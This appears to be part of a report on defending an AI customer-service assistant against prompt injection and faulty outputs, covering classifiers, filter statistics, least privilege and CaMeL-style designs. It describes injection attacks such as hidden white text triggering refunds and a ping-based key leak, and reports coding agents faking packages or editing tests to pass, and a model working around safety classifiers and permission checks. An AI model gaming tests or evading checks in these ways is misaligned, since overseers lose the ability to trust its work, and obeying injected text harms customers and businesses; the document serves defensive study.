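Better prompting helps only somewhat. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small models in four programming languages. Giving the models information from the registry reduced invented package names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. *YUL* (2026), which presents a tool for blocking outdated packages, notes that lowering a model's error rate can't guarantee that invented packages stay out of a project.

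Checking that a package exists before installing it stops a name that nobody has registered, but fails once an attacker has registered the name, which is when the check matters most. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small models that developers can run on their own computers, and half of the 179 suspicious names they flagged already existed on PyPI. That share may be too high, because 36 of the flags were for "pil", and Python code correctly uses "PIL" to refer to a real package called Pillow. Even so, the shop's installer should accept only packages and versions on an approved list, and a developer should look into any new name before adding it.

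### Structured output and its limits

Several of these fixes replace free text with a small set of choices. Developers can extend this to a whole output by defining a schema, a description of the fields it must contain and the type of value each can hold. A refund request might look like this:

```json
{"action": "refund", "order_no": "4417", "amount_pence": 3000, "reason": "faulty"}
```

The schema could require an order number made only of digits, a whole number of pence from 1 to 5,000, and one of four reasons, and forbid extra fields. The software then rejects any request that doesn't match. Some systems also enforce the schema while the model is writing, by excluding tokens that would violate it. Either way, an attacker can't insert a script or a second command into the request, because no field accepts free text. If the shop later adds a free-text field for comments, that field will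 need encoding like any other text.

A schema checks only the form of a request. The request above is valid even if the customer's order was 4471, if the kettle cost £20, or if the shop already refunded it on Monday. It is also valid if a fraudster tricked the model into believing the kettle was faulty. The software has to compare the request with the facts to catch any of these problems.

A badly designed schema can cause wrong answers. If "refund" is the only action it allows, a model that receives an unclear email has no valid way to ask for help, so the shop should add an action such as "ask a person".

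An experiment with coding agents supports this. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) told agents to set up software that needed a package they couldn't obtain, so no honest setup could pass the tests. In one existing system, the agent faked the missing package or changed the tests in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with one. The tests passed, but the software didn't really work. Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested with it cheated in any of 16 runs.

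The numbers are small and the task is very different from customer service, but the prompt's effect is relevant to the shop. In another existing system, a way to report problems worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. If the shop's standing instructions emphasise closing complaints quickly, the assistant may rarely choose "ask a person", even when that is right.

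## Checking outputs before they are used

A refund request can match its schema perfectly and still ask for money that the shop doesn't owe. Catching that takes a check on what the output means, made before anyone acts on it. The shop has four kinds to choose from:

| Check | Input | Decision | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or range check | Refund request | Is the amount within what the customer paid? | Block the payment |
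| Comparison with trusted records | Draft and product record | Do the facts in the draft match the record? | Rewrite the draft from the record |
| Second model as judge | Email, draft and records | Does the draft answer the question, and do the records support it? | Rewrite once, then send to a person |
| Output classifier | Reply, often with the request | Does the harm score exceed a set threshold? | Block, or let a weaker model answer |

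### Rules and trusted records

Rules suit anything that software can count or look up. The payment software already enforces the £50 limit, but a more useful rule depends on the order:

refund ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded

Once the refund tool records its payments, this rule blocks the second £30 refund for the faulty kettle. Rules work less well on free text. The shop could hold every draft that contains the word "nuts", but that rule would miss "yes, it's safe for your son" in reply to a customer whose son can't eat almonds.

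Comparison with records catches errors that look fine on the page, such as the wrong guarantee period for a kettle. The difficulty is finding the claim in a paragraph of prose. The shop can avoid this by having the model leave a gap for the software to fill from the record:

```text
Your kettle has a guarantee of {guarantee_length}.
```

The model can still pick the wrong kettle, so the software should take the product number from the order. The record must also be one strangers can't write to, which excludes the delivery notes customers type and the assistant's own notes in memory.

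NCSC and CISA advise organisations to manage AI-generated content according to the sensitivity of its source material, so a draft based on an order record needs as much protection as the record. Microsoft recommends redacting outputs before data leaves the system. The shop could protect customers' privacy by removing every postal address from its drafts and having staff add one back only when a customer needs it. A former partner trying to get a woman's address would then have to persuade an employee as well as manipulate the model.

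### A second model as judge

Some faults can be found only by reading the draft. For example, a draft can match the records on every fact but answer only one of a customer's two questions. A second model can read the email, the draft and the records, then answer specific questions about them. Asking which sentence the records contradict gives staff something they can check, whereas asking whether the reply is good invites a vague answer.

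*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used models as judges to test Anthropic's safeguards. For each dangerous question, a model wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a detailed answer. Further calls to a model checked how many criteria a reply met. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many as a reply from a model without safeguards. Splitting the judgement into small parts makes it easier to inspect, but any error by the judge passes into the published results.

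If the judge reads the customer's email, hidden instructions in it can mislead the judge as well as the assistant. The shop can limit the damage by accepting only a few fixed answers from the judge and giving it no tools. The judge could still wrongly approve a draft, but it couldn't pay anyone.

When a draft fails, the software can return it to the assistant with the judge's reason, but each rewrite is another chance for a bad draft to get through. If the judge misses 5% of bad drafts, independently of one another, and the assistant writes three bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The software should therefore send the email to a person after one failed rewrite.

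### Classifiers that read along

An output classifier is a model trained to judge whether another model's output is harmful or outside policy. It produces a score, and the software acts when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic built the best-documented examples to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) in requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

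*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules on what is and isn't allowed. Models then used those rules to generate large numbers of example requests and replies, and the developers trained classifiers on them. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the reply as the model wrote it.

The 2026 version checks the question and reply together, because a reply can look harmless without the question. It also adds a probe, a small formula that uses the numbers the guarded model computes internally while it writes. After each token, the probe estimates whether the exchange is harmful. A high score on one odd token could stop a harmless reply, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training. In use, they keep a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

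Such a probe is hard to train because each exchange has only one label, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless sentence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the points in the exchange where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, but training heavily penalises a high score in a harmless exchange.

If the running score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange and the software combines the two:

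final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Checking text as it is generated suits a chat service, where people expect words to appear immediately, but anything someone has already read can't be withdrawn. The shop's drafts wait in a queue for staff anyway, so its filters can check each draft in full.

### What the tests found

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to compute use and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new version adds about 1% to compute use and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

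For the new version, Cunningham and colleagues invited people to find one approach that would work on eight dangerous questions. They counted a serious bypass when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. They also rebuilt the 2025 design for comparison and tested two intermediate ones:

| Design | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused | Relative computing cost |
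|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and credible. The security gain over the other new designs is less certain, because one bypass is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run up to about 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the 2025 design. The designs also guarded different models, and the bounty rules and questions changed between tests. Nobody found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the last design in the table, but expert testers outside the bounty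 programme found one, with substantial effort, against the design listed above it.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the fall is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of live queries. The final design also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes it better evidence than a test on invented questions.

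These classifiers cover a narrow subject. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers exclude ordinary fraud and scams, although other classifiers may cover some of the excluded topics. None of the results above shows that a filter would detect a fake delivery notice, and a weapons filter is not designed to flag "this cake contains no nuts". The shop would have to build or buy filters for its own risks and test for itself how well they work.

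### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic may send it to another model instead of refusing it. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. It did the same with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. Fewer than 5% of sessions were affected.

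The reasoning is that the danger comes from the stronger model's capabilities. Anthropic found that with the fallback active, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. A fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. That let Anthropic set a wide "safety margin", which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless.

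The rules have since changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, chemistry and some AI development work, and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If the shop used Fable, a customer's question about a poisonous weedkiller might cause a switch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November model keeps its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

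Switching models can lower performance on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity classifiers reacted to tasks unrelated to hacking. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker fallback model. That model therefore needs its own safeguards.

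Switches can also confuse anyone evaluating a system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Hidden changes are worse, and Anthropic originally planned to make Fable less effective at some AI development work without telling the user. After protests, it made the safeguard visible and apologised in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The shop's web page should likewise show staff which model wrote a draft and which check it failed.

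*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a refusal reaches the developer's software as an ordinary successful response, with "refusal" as the stop reason. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake it for a finished reply. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface must also request the fallback on every call, including those made by a retry button, which are easy to overlook.

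If the classifier stops Fable partway through a reply, the weaker model can continue from the text already written. But developers must drop any half-written tool call, because software that tried to repair one could turn a refund of 3,000 pence into a refund of 30.

A weaker model would do little to reduce most of the shop's risks. It is no more likely to state correctly whether a cake contains nuts, so questions about food should still go to the trained employee, with a short automatic message telling the customer that a person will reply.

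### Five harmful outputs in 50,000

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of the shop's 50,000 daily outputs are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

Harmful outputs caught: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 a day

False alarms: 49,995 × 0.005 ≈ 250 a day

Real share of all alarms: 4.75 ÷ 254.7 ≈ 1.9%

Harmful outputs missed: 5 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 91 a year

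The filter raises about 255 alarms a day, and roughly one in 54 is real. If it blocked every flagged draft, about 250 customers a day would wait for no good reason. If it sent the drafts to human reviewers instead, they would see so many harmless ones that they might start approving flagged drafts by habit.

The filter is still worth having. Without it, staff would have to find one harmful draft in every 10,000. With it, two people working eight-hour shifts could spend nearly four minutes on each of the 255 flagged drafts, whereas 30 people checking every draft would have 17 seconds for each.

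Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real more than catching a few extra harmful outputs would. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless outputs, the shop would have about 30 alarms a day and 16% of them would be real. If it caught 99% of harmful outputs instead of 95% but still wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones, the real share would stay below 2%. Anthropic's latest classifier refuses about 0.05% of queries, but it screens for a few kinds of dangerous content, which is easier than detecting wrong answers about kettles and cakes.

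A stricter filter misses fewer harmful outputs but flags more harmless ones, so the shop should set a different threshold for each kind of harm, strict for anything about allergies and looser for rudeness.

### When a second filter helps

Ninety-one missed outputs a year may be too many, and the obvious remedy is a second filter. The chance that both miss a harmful output is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

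If each misses 5% and their errors are independent, the result is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. But a draft that the first filter missed may be hard for any filter to catch:

| Second filter also misses | Both miss | Harmful outputs missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of what the first missed (independent) | 0.25% | About 5 |
| 50% of what the first missed | 2.5% | About 46 |
| Everything the first missed | 5% | About 91 |

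Evidence suggests that similar filters make similar errors. Cunningham and colleagues scored jailbreak attempts with their probe and with two separate classifiers, one larger than the other. The two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's did with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

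This supports combining filters that work in different ways, but it doesn't show that any pair is independent. The result comes from one company and covers one subject, and the researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same data they tested it on. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so the choice of weights probably didn't create the advantage. Buying the second filter from another supplier may not be enough, because the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini coincided strongly on forecasting questions.

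The shop can measure how much the filters' errors overlap by running both on 1,000 drafts known to be bad and counting how many get past both. If each filter misses 50 and their errors are independent, two or three drafts should get past both. If 25 do, the second filter is catching only half of the drafts the first one missed, rather than the expected 95%. Comparing drafts with the order record works well alongside a classifier, because it uses information that the wording of the draft doesn't contain.

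How the filters are combined matters as much as which filters are chosen. The table's figures are for an arrangement in which either filter can stop a draft, which could double the false alarms to 500 a day. In a cascade, the second filter reads only what the first has flagged, and the software blocks a draft only if both flag it. False alarms could then drop to about one a day if the errors were independent, but a harmful draft would get through if either filter missed it. Two filters that each catch 95% of harmful drafts would together miss 9.75% of them, or 178 a year. This is why Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks. In their final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage.

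### Updates, cost and languages

A separate classifier reads only text, so it works with any model. The shop can add one to the model it rents and keep it when it changes supplier, although it should test the classifier again with the new model. Probes are the exception, because they need access to the model's internal activations.

Developers can also update a classifier without retraining the model it guards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. An update can also make a classifier intervene less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests after it spent several weeks rewriting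 the classifier's rules and retraining it. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

The main argument against relying on filters is that determined attackers adapt to them. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

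A filter can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic's monitoring caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A filter on the shop's refund requests therefore belongs in the payment software, where the assistant can't switch it off.

Cost depends mostly on how much text the expensive filter reads. For a cascade:

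cost per output = cost of first filter + share passed on × cost of second filter

In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger second one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they used 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. A probe uses even less. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

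A cascade also keeps delays short for most people, because only flagged drafts go through the second filter. Delays are longest when a draft has to wait for human review. If the reviewers leave at six, a customer whose draft is wrongly flagged at seven waits overnight.

Those delays may affect some people more than others, because Microsoft's warning about uneven performance across languages applies to filters too. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 50,000 daily drafts are in Polish, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of those but only 0.41% of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but Polish speakers are about 12 times as likely as others to wait for a reviewer.

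Harmful drafts that the filter misses are harder to see, because few of the five harmful drafts a day will be in Polish. The shop would need Polish speakers to write harmful drafts for a test. If the filter caught all of 60 such drafts, the team could be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of drafts like them. Translating an English test set would be cheaper, but it would leave out the spelling mistakes, slang and mixed languages in real customers' emails.

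## Limiting what a misled model can do

Some misleading emails will get past the filters, however many the shop adds, so the shop also has to limit what the assistant can do once an email has misled it.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts for other people, using powers they don't have. A confused deputy is one that an outsider tricks into using those powers for the outsider's benefit. The shop's assistant is a deputy because it can issue refunds and strangers can't. A stranger who misleads it doesn't need to steal a password, because the refund request comes from the assistant's own login and looks valid, although nobody at the shop wanted it.

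Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. In December 2025, David C argued that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", which no such fix can fully secure. Parameterised queries solved database injection by keeping commands and values separate, but a model has no built-in separation between the two for developers to enforce. Training the model to favour the shop's instructions, or marking the email as outside text, makes an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out.

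The claim that nobody will fully fix prompt injection is a forecast. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes a similar prediction and calls it a conjecture. The evidence for it is that attackers have repeatedly defeated defences built into models, first in image recognition and then in language models. Newer models resist better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks in its tests without any added defence, but warns that attackers who adapt to the model might do better. In a large public competition, attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

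David C's advice holds even if the forecast is too pessimistic. While attacks remain possible, developers should use ordinary software to restrict what a misled model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C fears a repeat of database injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked only around 2010, after developers had built many websites without protection.

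### Fewer powers, for less time

Least privilege is the simplest way to limit the damage, and the shop can apply it without redesigning the assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC advises giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time, and never giving them unrestricted access to sensitive data.

A permanent login to the order database would let a misled assistant read any order at any time. For each customer email, the shop could instead issue a new credential that gives access only to that customer's orders and expires after two minutes. A misleading email could then expose one customer's orders instead of every customer's. A credential that leaked into the logs would have expired by the time anyone found it. CyberScoop reports that *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also recommends short-lived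 credentials, along with a separate verified identity for each agent.

An agent with a valid credential can still take an action it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a customer can ask for a refund but can't issue one, so an assistant that has read the customer's email should be able to request a refund but not pay it. This rule would stop the white-text attack, but it would also end automatic refunds.

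Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A general-purpose agent gets its task from a user's request, and the permissions it needs may change partway through. Developers can also misjudge what a permission allows. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. An attacker could hide instructions in a file that made the agent leak passwords and keys through the address lookup that `ping` performs. Least privilege is easier to apply to the shop's assistant because it has few tools and repeats the same tasks.

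### At most two powers out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of powers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

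An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read the attacker's text, access valuable data and send that data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An agent that needs all three should not work on its own, and needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

The shop's assistant has all three properties. The shop can't restrict it to trusted senders, because most customers are strangers. The shop could have it handle some email without private data, such as questions about opening hours. It could also let the assistant read orders and write drafts but leave all outside action to staff. Staff already approve replies, although a 17-second check is weak approval. Refunds are paid automatically, so under Meta's rule the shop would have to stop doing that or add a reliable check. The assistant's memory is also a problem, because saving a note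 is a change that can affect a later session.

An agent can change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The change must be one-way because a malicious web page may still be influencing the model.

The rule is quick to apply, so it is a good first check on a design, but it is crude because it treats a £5 refund and a £5,000 bank transfer alike. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, invented facts or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

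### Six patterns for safer agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
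|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong permitted action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
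| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Falsify the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before outside data arrives | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words once the model has turned them into a request | Influence the request itself |

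The shop's fixed database queries are a form of action selector. Map-reduce would suit a weekly count of complaints about broken mugs, because a malicious email could then distort only its own entry.

Each pattern has a drawback. In one case study, an agent that answers questions from a database no longer shows the query results to the model. This prevents text hidden in the database from misleading the model, but the model also can't check whether the results answer the question. In another, a furniture retailer's chatbot accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list, so it rejects reasonable requests that nobody predicted.

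Plan-then-execute protects an agent from text it reads later, but not from malicious text in the original request. This matters for the shop because a customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. If the model planned its work from the email, white text in it could add a refund to the plan. The request must therefore come from the shop, in fixed wording such as "Handle the next email under our returns policy", and the software must treat the email only as data.

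### A refund under CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. CaMeL repairs a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025) explains the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never receives the notes, but the reading model does, and hidden text in them can make it return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The software then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

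In CaMeL, the planning model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan, labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against human-written rules.

For the shop, a simplified version would work like this:

1. **The shop sets the task.** Its software gives the planning model the fixed request and a list of tools, but not the email.

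2. **The planning model writes the plan:**

```python
email = get_next_email()
order_no = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", email)
amount = ask_reader("How many pence should we refund?", email)
issue_refund(order_no, amount)
```

3. **The reading model reads the email.** It has no tools. White text in the email misleads it into answering 5000, which is £50.

4. **The interpreter labels the answer.** The amount came from the email, so it carries the label "customer's email". The planning model never sees the email or the amount.

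5. **A rule stops the refund.** The shop allows `issue_refund` only if the amount comes from its own order record. The label shows that it doesn't, so the interpreter refuses the call and passes the email to a member of staff.

The planning model never reads the email, so the email can't add a refund to the plan. If the plan already contains a refund, the email can't set the amount. Neither protection depends on a model recognising the attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for bank payments, which blocks a transfer if the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning it comes from an untrusted source.

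As written, the plan would also block every honest refund, because it always takes the amount from the email. A better plan looks up the order and uses the amount recorded there:

```python
order = find_order(order_no, email.sender)
issue_refund(order.number, order.amount_due)
```

The order number came from the email, and labels pass to every value derived from a labelled one, so a strict rule would treat the whole order record as tainted. The shop has to decide what makes the record trustworthy again. It could require ordinary software to confirm that the order belongs to the sender, that the warehouse has received the item and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. If those checks work, a misleading email can at most make the refund tool issue a refund that the shop already owes. Even then, only some fields of the record deserve trust, because the shop sets the price but the customer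 types the delivery note.

### Security gained and tasks lost

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested CaMeL on cases that closely resemble the shop's. In one, an agent settles a dispute about a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy to claim $1,074.99. The researchers ran 90 such cases on five models, with and without attacks, and compared several defences:

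| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspicious text (DRIFT's isolator) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Limits on tool calls, written by a model (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent failed almost seven of every eight normal tasks. The two results may be linked, because most of these attacks corrupt an action that the task requires and can't succeed if the agent never reaches that action.

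*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which looks for injected text and removes it, let 7.5% of attacks through and kept task completion at 90%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance. In their tests on groups of agents that pass work to each other, CaMeL cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

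Peters-Gill and colleagues separated planning from reading but set no rules about data. Zhang and colleagues also required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, but they did not test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5. Neither study shows how many tasks a current model would fail under rules that developers had carefully fitted to one business.

A partial version of CaMeL may not help at all. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a simplified defence that kept CaMeL's idea of fixing the rules in advance but left out its interpreter and reading model. This defence only checked commands before they ran, and it gave no measurable protection. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptation.

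Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it received any data. Suppose a customer's email concerns two orders. An ordinary agent would look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for it. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so developers must document the tools more fully.

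### Successors to CaMeL

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a related system that hides untrusted content from the planning model. The model chooses each step after the previous one has finished, so the agent doesn't need a complete plan at the start.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept the complete plan and made it much longer. Their agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, where a cookie notice or login page may appear at any time. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for an older set of office tasks. The agent retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models running without the protection.

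CaMeLoT checks a plan before any of it runs. Software explores every path through the plan, and if one breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries again. This avoids starting a plan that the interpreter would later stop. The rules can also cover the whole task, for example by requiring that every email gets a reply or reaches a member of staff. A check on individual tool calls would not detect that a customer never got an answer. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

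Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of agents. In their demonstration, every agent was running CaMeL. A main agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, summarised them and asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. Text hidden in the database ended up in that request. The second agent's planning model treated the request as trusted, and the agent also emailed the details to an outsider. The shop would face the same risk if one agent summarised emails and another paid refunds.

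Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and fetched data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it in testing, and it lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a mathematical language for describing such systems, identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a plan starts with `approved = True` and changes it to `False` only if the reading model classifies the complaint as doubtful. If a misleading email causes the model to classify the complaint as genuine, `approved` never changes and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this gap.

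### Is the protection worth the cost?

An assistant that fails most of its tasks is no use to the shop, even if it is secure. But the agents in these tests had to plan many different tasks, while the shop handles thousands of refunds in much the same way. Its developers could write the refund plan once, test it, and use a model only to read the emails. This would remove the planning model's mistakes and keep the labels. For unusual requests, staff could use a more flexible assistant that has no refund tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models and that developers should build narrower ones, though this helps less if someone wants one assistant for everything.

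The CaMeL paper, quoted by Willison, also acknowledges that users have to write the rules and keep them up to date, and that balancing security with convenience is hard. If the rules are too strict, the system asks for approval so often that people start approving everything.

Having a model write the rules has not worked well so far. Progent does this, and it blocked fewer than 8% of the harmful tool calls made by the two models that Zhang and colleagues looked at closely. Nikolaou and colleagues have a model propose some rules and use ordinary code to reject those that are malformed or name tools that don't exist, but this doesn't catch a well-formed rule that is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking whether a policy matches what people intended as an open research problem. The shop can write its own rules because it has only a few risky tools, but a company with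 hundreds would find this much harder.

Some attacks use only permitted actions. In the dispute over the damaged item, the agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a rule about which tools it may use won't prevent a refund of the wrong amount. A false statement about the authorised amount is also hard for text filters to detect, because it looks like ordinary evidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DRIFT's isolator cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what to do, but attacks that misstated the facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

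Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the source of a value has the authority to set it. A customer can say why they are unhappy, but the amount they paid should come from the shop's records. CaMeL's labels can enforce that distinction, but they can't reveal a lie about something only the customer knows, such as whether a mug arrived broken. The shop would need other evidence for that, such as the returned mug.

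An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. If the shop's plan pays for broken items at once but requires proof that a parcel is missing, a dishonest customer will say the item is broken. The plan runs as designed but takes the branch the customer prefers.

### What the guarantee covers

The shop's version of CaMeL guarantees that no email can make the refund tool pay an amount the rules forbid. This guarantee holds only if every refund request passes through the interpreter, the interpreter tracks labels correctly, the shop's records are accurate, and the rules match what the shop intended.

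The guarantee also applies when there is no attacker. If the reading model invents a £50 refund while reading a harmless email, the amount still carries the label "customer's email" and the interpreter blocks the payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that security rules should block a forbidden action whether it results from manipulation, a model's error or a model pursuing the wrong goal.

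The rules don't catch mistakes that comply with them. If a customer returns two kettles, one for a refund and one for a replacement, and the reading model mixes them up, the shop refunds the wrong kettle even though the amount comes from a genuine order record and every check passes. If the planning model misapplies the returns policy and leaves out a refund that the shop owes, no payment rule will add it. The rules also treat staff as trusted, so they don't stop an employee from asking for a fake delivery notice.

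The guarantee is weakest for the wording of replies. A rule can ensure that a reply goes only to the customer who wrote in, but not that the reply is true, so the shop still needs its trained employee to answer questions about food.

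## Isolation and human approval

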